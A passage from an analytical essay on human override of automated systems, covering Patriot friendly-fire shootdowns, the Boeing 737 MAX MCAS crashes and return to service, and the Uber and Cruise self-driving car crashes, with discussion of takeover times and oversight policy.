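The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, then imposed a much tighter restriction. It barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley considers that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units fired no more missiles during the invasion and, luckily, faced no more ballistic missiles. Restart authority had moved from the units that ran the system to the Air Force, whose own aircraft were at risk from it. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Air Force still authorised every Patriot shot.

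The Defense Science Board examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that air defence systems did not share data well enough for a battery's operators to know what was around them. It recommended better IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control over batteries.

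Hawley is less confident about operator control. After the war, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Drawing on research similar to the automation bias experiments, Hawley argues that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

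Hawley had argued much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he reports that a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account vindicates him, which is a reason for some caution, but his evidence from after 2003 is harder to dismiss. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, taught operators to question the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. It did not make training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In later operational tests of software upgrades, the same sorts of errors occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

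### Guaranteed time or better design

If crews are unreliable at the last moment, one response is to give them more time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants at least five seconds to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting engagement. The number comes partly from studies of drivers who take over from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding improves with more time, up to about seven seconds. Commanders could waive the minimum, and systems that intercept incoming munitions would be exempt.

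That exemption would probably have covered both shootdowns, because in each case the system had classified its target as an incoming missile. A five-second rule would also have made little difference in the Tornado shootdown if the Patriot crew had a full minute to decide, as the British inquiry found. The essay concedes that five seconds might not have prevented that shootdown. Extra time helps when the operator can use it to learn something, for example by asking a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace whether a friendly aircraft is nearby.

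Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that in combat a last-second human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an automated system, because an operator under fire has no more information than the system and is also stressed and tired. He says people should decide beforehand, in the design and the rules of engagement, how many missed threats to accept in return for fewer wrongful attacks. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of its engagements, rather than second-guess each shot.

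The Tornado shootdown supports much of this. The overly broad criteria, the rules of engagement and the routes home that ignored the Patriots' positions were all decided in advance, and the inquiry criticised each of them. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back and blames a way of buying military software in which soldiers can comment only once it is too late to change the design. It quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel, which the Army fielded even though it was so sensitive that "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The article also describes a Patriot's failure in 1991 to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers. A timing error had grown while the Patriot's computer ran for a long time without a reboot. Specialists had already written a patch but had not treated it as a priority.

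Santoro's claim that the operator knows no more than the system is not always true. It was roughly true of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado only because their communications were missing. The British inquiry thought a better view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. Santoro's alternative also needs someone with the authority and the will to act on a pattern. By 24 March there had been one shootdown, which killed the British crew, and commanders responded with the standby order.

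Others want to keep human decisions close to the moment of action but make them harder to bypass. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, call passive monitoring insufficient and propose mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. Burak Oktenli, in another essay for the Modern War Institute, proposes that a system should pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if it does not receive authorisation. A mechanism outside the AI system would enforce this.

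Oktenli's rule might have saved the F/A-18, provided that "ready" and "fire" were separate commands. The tactical director never meant to authorise a shot, so the hold would have expired and the launcher would not have fired. The same rule is dangerous when the missile is real, because a crew that is slow to answer lets it through. For Patriot in 2003, the Defense Science Board's count implies nine occasions when a failure to fire could have killed people on the ground.

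### Directive 3000.09

US policy does not settle this argument. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The phrase does not set a minimum time or a point at which someone must approve a shot. More concretely, the directive requires the interface to make clear which actions operators have to perform and which the system will perform. That information could have stopped the tactical director from giving his order. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

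The directive also requires the armed services to test any changes made to a weapon after its initial operational tests, and to monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon again, before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations against urgent or massed attacks, probably including Patriot, are exempt from this senior review but must still be tested.

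Under these provisions, a change to the weapon or its surroundings triggers new tests. Between 23 March and 2 April 2003, Patriot's software and the crowded sky around it may have changed very little, but commanders had learned a great deal about the system's errors. A rule for restarts would have to treat an accident as a reason to test again, even if nobody had altered anything. Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services likewise may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Whether a fatal malfunction would count depends on how officials interpret "material change".

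A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

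## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilot override, grounding and return to service

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let other aircraft of the type keep flying and gave their pilots a revised emergency procedure. Commanders had made a similar decision after the Tornado shootdown, when they left Patriot in service and relied on people to catch any further errors. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators then grounded the fleet, and the FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020.

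On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers, not AI. Pilots could override it in several ways, and Boeing assumed in its safety case that they would do so within seconds.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

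The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft is close to a stall or in a tight turn. Boeing added MCAS to restore the heavier feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop.

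MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the aircraft's angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle gets too large. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could lower the nose even when the aircraft was not close to stalling.

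Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement and later raised the limit to 2.5° at low speeds. At 0.27° a second, a 2.5° movement takes about nine seconds. The stabiliser can tilt only 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator.

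Pilots had three ways to respond:

- They could pull back on the control column, which raises the nose by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser.
- They could press electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser itself back.
- They could flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. After that they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

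Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was active. The electric trim switches stopped MCAS at once, but using them also reset it. If the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5° each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5°, the stabiliser is 1° out of position after the first round and 2° after the second. The third activation takes it to its limit, and the pilot loses control despite having overridden MCAS every time.

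### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing had to classify how dangerous an unwanted MCAS activation would be. It assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, pull back on the column, promptly trim away the extra force, and follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. MCAS would move the stabiliser by only about 1.1° in those four seconds.

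The three-second figure came from FAA guidance. KNKT also quotes guidance on testing autopilots and similar systems, under which pilots should wait *at least* three seconds after recognising a fault before they start to recover. Such a test checks whether an aircraft tolerates a short delay, but provides no evidence that ordinary crews will respond within three seconds.

Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Regulations allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that an angle-of-attack sensor on the MAX had failed about once in a million hours, which met the limit for a major failure but was ten times the limit for a hazardous one. The estimate is rough because it is based on one failure. Boeing's records for 17 years of 737 flights give a lower rate, with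 25 false stall warnings, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million hours. Still, the "major" classification, which depended on pilots overriding MCAS quickly, allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure behind it. The pilots therefore didn't face the alarms that a bad sensor also sets off. They had to catch one fault without other demands on their attention, much as people did in the 1993 monitoring experiment.

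KNKT adds that these tests never included repeated activations or the full 2.5° movement. The NTSB gives a slightly different account, in which pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 and left the classification unchanged. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each activation before the next began.

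### A successful override the night before

On 28 October 2018, a different Lion Air crew flew the aircraft that would crash the next morning. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high. At liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for the whole flight. Alerts also indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

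The captain handed control to the first officer, then cross-checked the instruments and found that his own were wrong. The first officer found the aircraft "too heavy to hold back". An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that it was diving. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he returned the switches to cutout and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

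KNKT found that the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, 55 times the four seconds Boeing had assumed. But their override worked, and it provided strong evidence about the fault, because the nose-down movement stopped when the motor was off and returned when it was on.

That evidence did not reach the maintenance engineers. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. He left out the shaking column, the uncommanded stabiliser movement and the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. An engineer flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, ran a test and released the aircraft for flight.

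An engineer in Denpasar had installed the sensor just before the flight to Jakarta, and a repair shop had earlier miscalibrated it. The installation test should have revealed an error of 21°, but the engineer did not record the readings, and the photographs he later offered as proof showed a different aircraft. Maintenance staff therefore returned an unsafe aircraft to service twice in one night, first without evidence that the repair had worked and then after repairing the wrong thing.

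### Lion Air Flight 610

The next morning's crew got the same false stall warning and instrument alerts. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the electric trim, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use it. The assumption that pilots would quickly and completely trim away the force on the column, and then recognise the cause, proved wrong.

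Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on aircraft without an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. The Lion Air pilots had learned to use the cutout switches for a "runaway stabiliser", which moves continuously, but MCAS stopped whenever they pressed the trim switches and resumed after five seconds. The first officer struggled to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic control gave the crew eight new headings to fly while they tried to diagnose the problem.

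The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer pressed the trim switches too briefly, and the stabiliser moved further out of position with each cycle. By the end he was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds for short periods, and the aircraft was still descending.

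### Four months with pilots as the safeguard

The FAA received an analysis of the flight data on 4 November and issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive described the signs of a false sensor reading, required crews to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, and emphasised that the cutout switches should stay off for the rest of the flight. The FAA intended the directive as an interim measure and also instructed Boeing to change the software.

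The FAA was confident in the directive partly because the crew on 28 October had survived. It concluded from that flight that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could identify it and handle it using existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for this, especially after a second crew had met the same fault and died. The successful crew also had a third pilot in the cockpit, and the captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor. The FAA may not have known those details in early November.

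Even if nine crews in ten could override MCAS after the directive, a rough calculation puts the chance of another crash within four months at about 3%. KNKT assumed a fleet of about 250 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year, and one sensor failure of this kind in 500,000 flight hours. Such a fleet flies about 167,000 hours in four months, so the chance of at least one more failure in that time was a little under 30%. The failure rate is uncertain, and the FAA could not have known that nine crews in ten would succeed, because nobody had tested ordinary crews with all the alarms sounding.

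Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's written instructions but did not require formal training. A pilot could therefore know the procedure but carry it out for the first time in an emergency.

### Why the cutout switches did not save Flight 302

Shortly after Flight 302 took off, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° higher than the right. The captain's control column shook, and the instruments disagreed as they had on the Lion Air flights. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain began to trim and undid part of the movement. MCAS activated again five seconds after he finished. He fully reversed the second movement, but part of the first remained. The crew then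 discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the directive required.

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but did not make the aircraft safe. They left the stabiliser where it was, with the nose still tending to drop, and disconnected the electric trim, the quickest way to correct it. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and the hand wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB concluded that the crew's failure to reduce thrust, and the resulting excessive speed, played a significant role. It also concluded that enough electric trim before and between uses of the cutout switches would have kept the column forces manageable.

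About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief uses of the electric trim, so the cutout switches were probably no longer in the cutout position. The crew most likely wanted to use the trim motor to help raise the nose. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft began its final dive.

| | Boeing's assumption | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air, 29 October | Ethiopian, 10 March |
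|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of electric trim | Prompt | After a 10-second MCAS movement | After a 10-second MCAS movement | About 12 seconds after MCAS started |
| Cutout switches | Used if the movement continued | Used after several activations | Not used | Used after the second activation, then apparently reversed |
| Result | Aircraft under control | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), came out almost four years after the crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable". The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed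 at the time. France's investigator, the BEA (2023), agreed with Ethiopia about MCAS's contribution but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the sensor failure and its first activation.

The NTSB may well be right that a crew who cut thrust, trimmed fully and only then used the cutout switches would have survived, but that doesn't make the directive an adequate safeguard. It had to work for crews who were startled, had never practised the procedure with these alarms, and faced a false stall warning seconds after take-off. The NTSB itself observed in 2019 that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and that experts generally want aircraft designed so that human errors have limited consequences. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between Boeing's assumptions and what crews did in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

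### The grounding and the repair

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. By then it had satellite tracking data showing a flight path similar to that of the Lion Air flight, and wreckage showing that the aircraft's configuration would have armed MCAS. This evidence suggested a link between the crashes but did not prove one. The FAA took another 20 months to clear the aircraft to fly again.

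Revalidation began with the cause. The FAA identified seven safety issues, of which the first three concerned MCAS directly. Boeing changed the software in response:

1. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not use them if they differ by more than 5.5°. The sensors had differed by about 21° on Flight 610 and 59° on Flight 302.
2. MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Pressing the trim switches no longer resets it.
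3. MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't always determine which sensor is right, so it switches MCAS off and shows the crew an alert that requires no action. This makes sense only if the aircraft is safe without MCAS, so Boeing and the FAA tested how the aircraft behaves in a stall with and without it. They found that the aircraft met the stall rules either way, though it still needs MCAS to meet separate rules on how heavy the control column must feel.

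Boeing's first proposal dealt mainly with when MCAS activates and resets. As the FAA reviewed and tested it, the work widened to the rest of the trim system. The review found a very unlikely fault in a flight control computer that would also have required quick action by the pilots, so Boeing made the two computers monitor each other and stop erroneous commands. Boeing also found some wiring that didn't meet separation rules and had to move or replace it. Knight Capital had not searched for related faults in this way when it made repairs after its 2011 trading error.

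For these other faults, as for MCAS, the FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. The original certification and the interim directive had both relied on a fast response. Pilots can still override the system, and Boeing added or revised eight procedures to help them.

### Ordinary crews, trained pilots and tested sensors

Boeing and the FAA tested the changes in an engineering simulator with crews that included both Boeing and airline pilots. They chose airline pilots with a range of licences, experience and cockpit roles to represent those who would fly the aircraft. The tests assessed the new procedures and alerts, and whether two pilots could handle the workload.

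A separate evaluation at London's Gatwick Airport ended on 22 September 2020. Airline crews and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the proposed training and found it acceptable. The FAA published the training requirements in draft, took public comments for about four weeks, and issued the final version on the day it lifted the grounding. US airline pilots then had to complete the training, which included MCAS, before flying the aircraft. This was a reversal, because one purpose of MCAS had been to make the 737 MAX similar enough to older 737s that pilots could switch without simulator training.

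Even after the new design was approved, each aircraft needed the required software, wiring and maintenance changes before it could be cleared to fly. Its operator also had to test both angle-of-attack sensors with a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle so that the reading can be checked. The engineer in Denpasar had no such fixture and had used an alternative method. The sensor repair manual now also requires an independent final check for the kind of calibration error that went unnoticed before the Lion Air crash.

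### Who could refuse

Boeing could propose a repair, but in the United States only the FAA could return the aircraft to service. KNKT had criticised the FAA for insufficient oversight of the Boeing unit to which it delegated certification work, and had found that Boeing did not submit required documents about the larger MCAS limit. For the repair, the FAA made all decisions itself about whether the MCAS changes complied with its rules.

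The FAA's approval did not bind other countries, so the authority to return the aircraft to service was divided among many regulators. Each could keep the aircraft on its own country's register grounded or set further conditions. The FAA recommended that they adopt its required changes and treat its pilot training as a minimum. Some foreign regulators also validated the design themselves alongside the FAA.

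The FAA also set up a board of experts who had not taken part in the original certification, several of them from other government agencies. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) lists tasks that Boeing had to complete to the board's satisfaction. For one task, a meeting in September 2019 led to a document explaining how Boeing's analyses of hazards to the whole aircraft related to its analyses of individual systems and component failures. The board closed the item only after evaluating that analysis. The board's role was advisory, but according to the FAA, the agency and Boeing adopted its recommendations.

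Nine foreign authorities joined the FAA in a separate review of how it had originally certified the flight controls. This was a different question from the advisory board's, because a repair can be sound even if the process that approved the faulty design is not.

These reviewers had more independence in their authority than in their evidence, since all the foreign regulators worked from identical data supplied by Boeing. The FAA reported about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of company testing. It also reported more than 60,000 hours of staff work in total, so its review went far beyond its own tests. But if Boeing's tests had omitted something, as its original simulator tests omitted the alarms, every reviewer could have missed it unless one of them thought to ask.

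### Objections and the FAA's replies

One concern was that pilots might not be strong enough to turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed. This may have prevented the Ethiopian crew from correcting the trim even after they had correctly disconnected the motor. The FAA required an analysis and tests of the forces involved. Boeing calculated them with a simulator model that it checked in flight, and used a mock-up of the wheels to measure how much force pilots could apply. The FAA accepted the results as showing that the system complied up to the aircraft's maximum operating speeds. The new limits on MCAS also make crews less likely to need to turn the wheel against such forces.

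A second objection is that the FAA lifted the grounding two years before Ethiopia published its final report, relying on that investigation's preliminary and interim findings. The FAA replied that it had addressed all the preliminary recommendations relevant to the aircraft's return. Waiting would have made little difference to the MCAS repair, since the final report again identified a single faulty sensor and repeated nose-down commands. Waiting might have produced more evidence about how crews behave, but the investigators' later dispute suggests that it would not have settled the matter.

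The FAA also left some contributing factors out of its review, including airlines' maintenance practices and the effectiveness of pilot training, arguing that other organisations should deal with them. This division is fair, but the Lion Air aircraft took off on its last flight partly because a captain's report was incomplete and an engineer worked on the wrong fault. The new software makes such a lapse less dangerous when it involves an angle-of-attack sensor, but for other faults the next crew still depends on what the last one wrote in the log.

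The NTSB's broadest criticism was that, for other aircraft, manufacturers could still assume pilots would respond quickly and correctly without testing this against all the alarms a failure could trigger. In September 2019, it recommended that the FAA require such checks for other airliners it had already certified and develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots. The problem remained after the grounding ended, and in 2023 a working group of GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, was still drafting recommendations on pilot response times and on how to choose test pilots who represent ordinary crews (GAMA, 2023).

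## Self-driving cars: Uber's crash in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct its software within seconds, and Uber assumed much the same of the operators in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

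Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath. This second manoeuvre was meant to make the car safe but did further harm. The Tempe crash differed in that nobody stopped the car in time.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and driving software. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

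| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
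| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors tracked the woman throughout, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It takes at least two positions to work out which way something is moving, so the software judged her to be either standing still or travelling along a lane, when she was walking steadily across the road. The software also didn't account for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them.

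At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency. The software then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. No sound alerted the operator when the delay began.

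When it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Besides the delay, Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, though the car could reach about 9 on that road, and had limited how quickly the braking could build up. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only to the low thirties (in mph). Also letting the braking build up four times as fast, as Uber later did,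 would have lowered it to a little over 20 mph, which is still dangerous for a pedestrian but much less likely to kill.

### The operator and the company

About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up again about one second before impact. The phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap of the test route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

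The driver had an unobstructed view of the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the car coming out of a bend. This seems conservative, because the calculation allows 2.1 seconds for the car to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. At the braking rate the police measured, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which would have given her nearly 2.7 seconds to begin full braking. On either figure she had a real chance to stop in time, but she was watching her phone.

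Uber had made this failure more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes about the software's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet for the notes, so that it could run more cars. Uber had installed cameras that filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, so more operators probably broke the rule without being caught.

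Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With its standard system on and no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. Even so, Uber had replaced a working automatic safeguard with a person who had little to do for hours at a time, and automation complacency develops under those conditions.

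The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

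One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault for weeks because they did not want to shut the reactor down. Other people had chosen the instruments and priorities that the operators were working with.

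The Tempe operator fits this description only in part. She could see the road and brake at any moment, and she broke a rule she knew. The machine did not mislead her, and she bears some of the blame. Elish's idea applies better to how the rest of the blame was assigned. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' supervised probation.

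That outcome is defensible, since criminal law usually concerns whether a particular person behaved recklessly, and she did, but it is a poor guide to preventing the next crash. If Uber had only replaced her, the next operator would have had the same phone slot below the tablet, the same uneventful laps and the same unwatched camera. A company that makes a person its last safeguard is responsible for finding out how often that safeguard fails, and Uber had already caught 18 people.

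### How long a takeover takes

An attentive operator, or one who heard the alarm earlier, would still have needed time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, that measured this time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do, and the slowest are the most likely to crash. The averages also exclude participants who never responded.

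Several things made takeovers slower when researchers compared conditions within the same study:

- Holding a device, such as a phone, added an average of 1.33 seconds.
- Drivers took about a second longer the first time than the second.
- An alert that drivers could only see added about 1.4 seconds compared with one that they could hear or feel, though few studies tested this.
- Surrounding traffic added about half a second.
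- Drivers with more time available used more of it, an average of 1.35 seconds.

Age had no consistent effect. The last item in the list is a reason to treat the averages with caution, because a driver who has ten seconds may sensibly spend some of them checking the mirrors. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, within the 1.9 to 2.7 seconds that an attentive operator in Tempe would have had after the bend, so she would probably have had just enough time to stop. An operator who kept a foot above the brake pedal, as Uber required, might have been faster. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody gets hurt, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the times may not carry over exactly to real roads.

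Experience also affects takeover tests. An operator who has driven the same loop 73 times, as the Tempe operator had, is probably not expecting a takeover, unlike a test participant who has had one in the past half hour. Companies that measure takeover times to justify relying on a person should therefore measure the first takeover after a long period without one.

### A hand on the wheel and control of the car

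Takeover time ends when the driver first does something, whether or not it is the right thing. Zhang and colleagues note that some of the fastest responses in the studies were also hazardous, with severe braking or steering. A startled driver who swerves after one second has a better takeover time than one who looks in the mirror and brakes smoothly after three.

An article on AI agents by TinyFish reports two findings on how drivers perform after they take back control. In a simulator study of 79 people, those who had been occupied with a text or a video took hold of the wheel no later than those who had been watching the road, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. A 2026 review put the time needed to recover acceptable control at two to three times the takeover time. The article names neither study, so the ratio is best treated as an illustration of the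 problem, not as a design figure.

At 50 km/h, a common speed limit in towns, a car covers 13.9 metres a second.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover | 2.7 s | 38 m |
| The same with a device in the hand | about 4.1 s | 56 m |
| Recovery afterwards, at two to three times the average takeover | 5.4 to 8.2 s | 76 to 113 m |

Braking hard from 50 km/h takes about another 14 metres, so a driver with an average takeover time stops roughly 52 metres after the alert. Whether the driver has fully regained control hardly matters if they only need to brake, but it matters a great deal if they have to steer through traffic, because the car may travel more than 100 metres before they are driving properly again.

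Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should try to give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards from further away, instead of trying to make them react faster. Uber's car had such sensors and detected the woman from 107 metres away, but its software took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds before impact to recognise an emergency.

### Cruise's car stops and moves off again

A car without a driver avoids the takeover problem, but its software has to find a safe state by itself. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. The driver of the first car fled.

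Cruise's software then had to classify the collision. The car was supposed to stay where it was after some collisions and pull over after others to avoid blocking traffic. The software misclassified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. It dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), before coming to a final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

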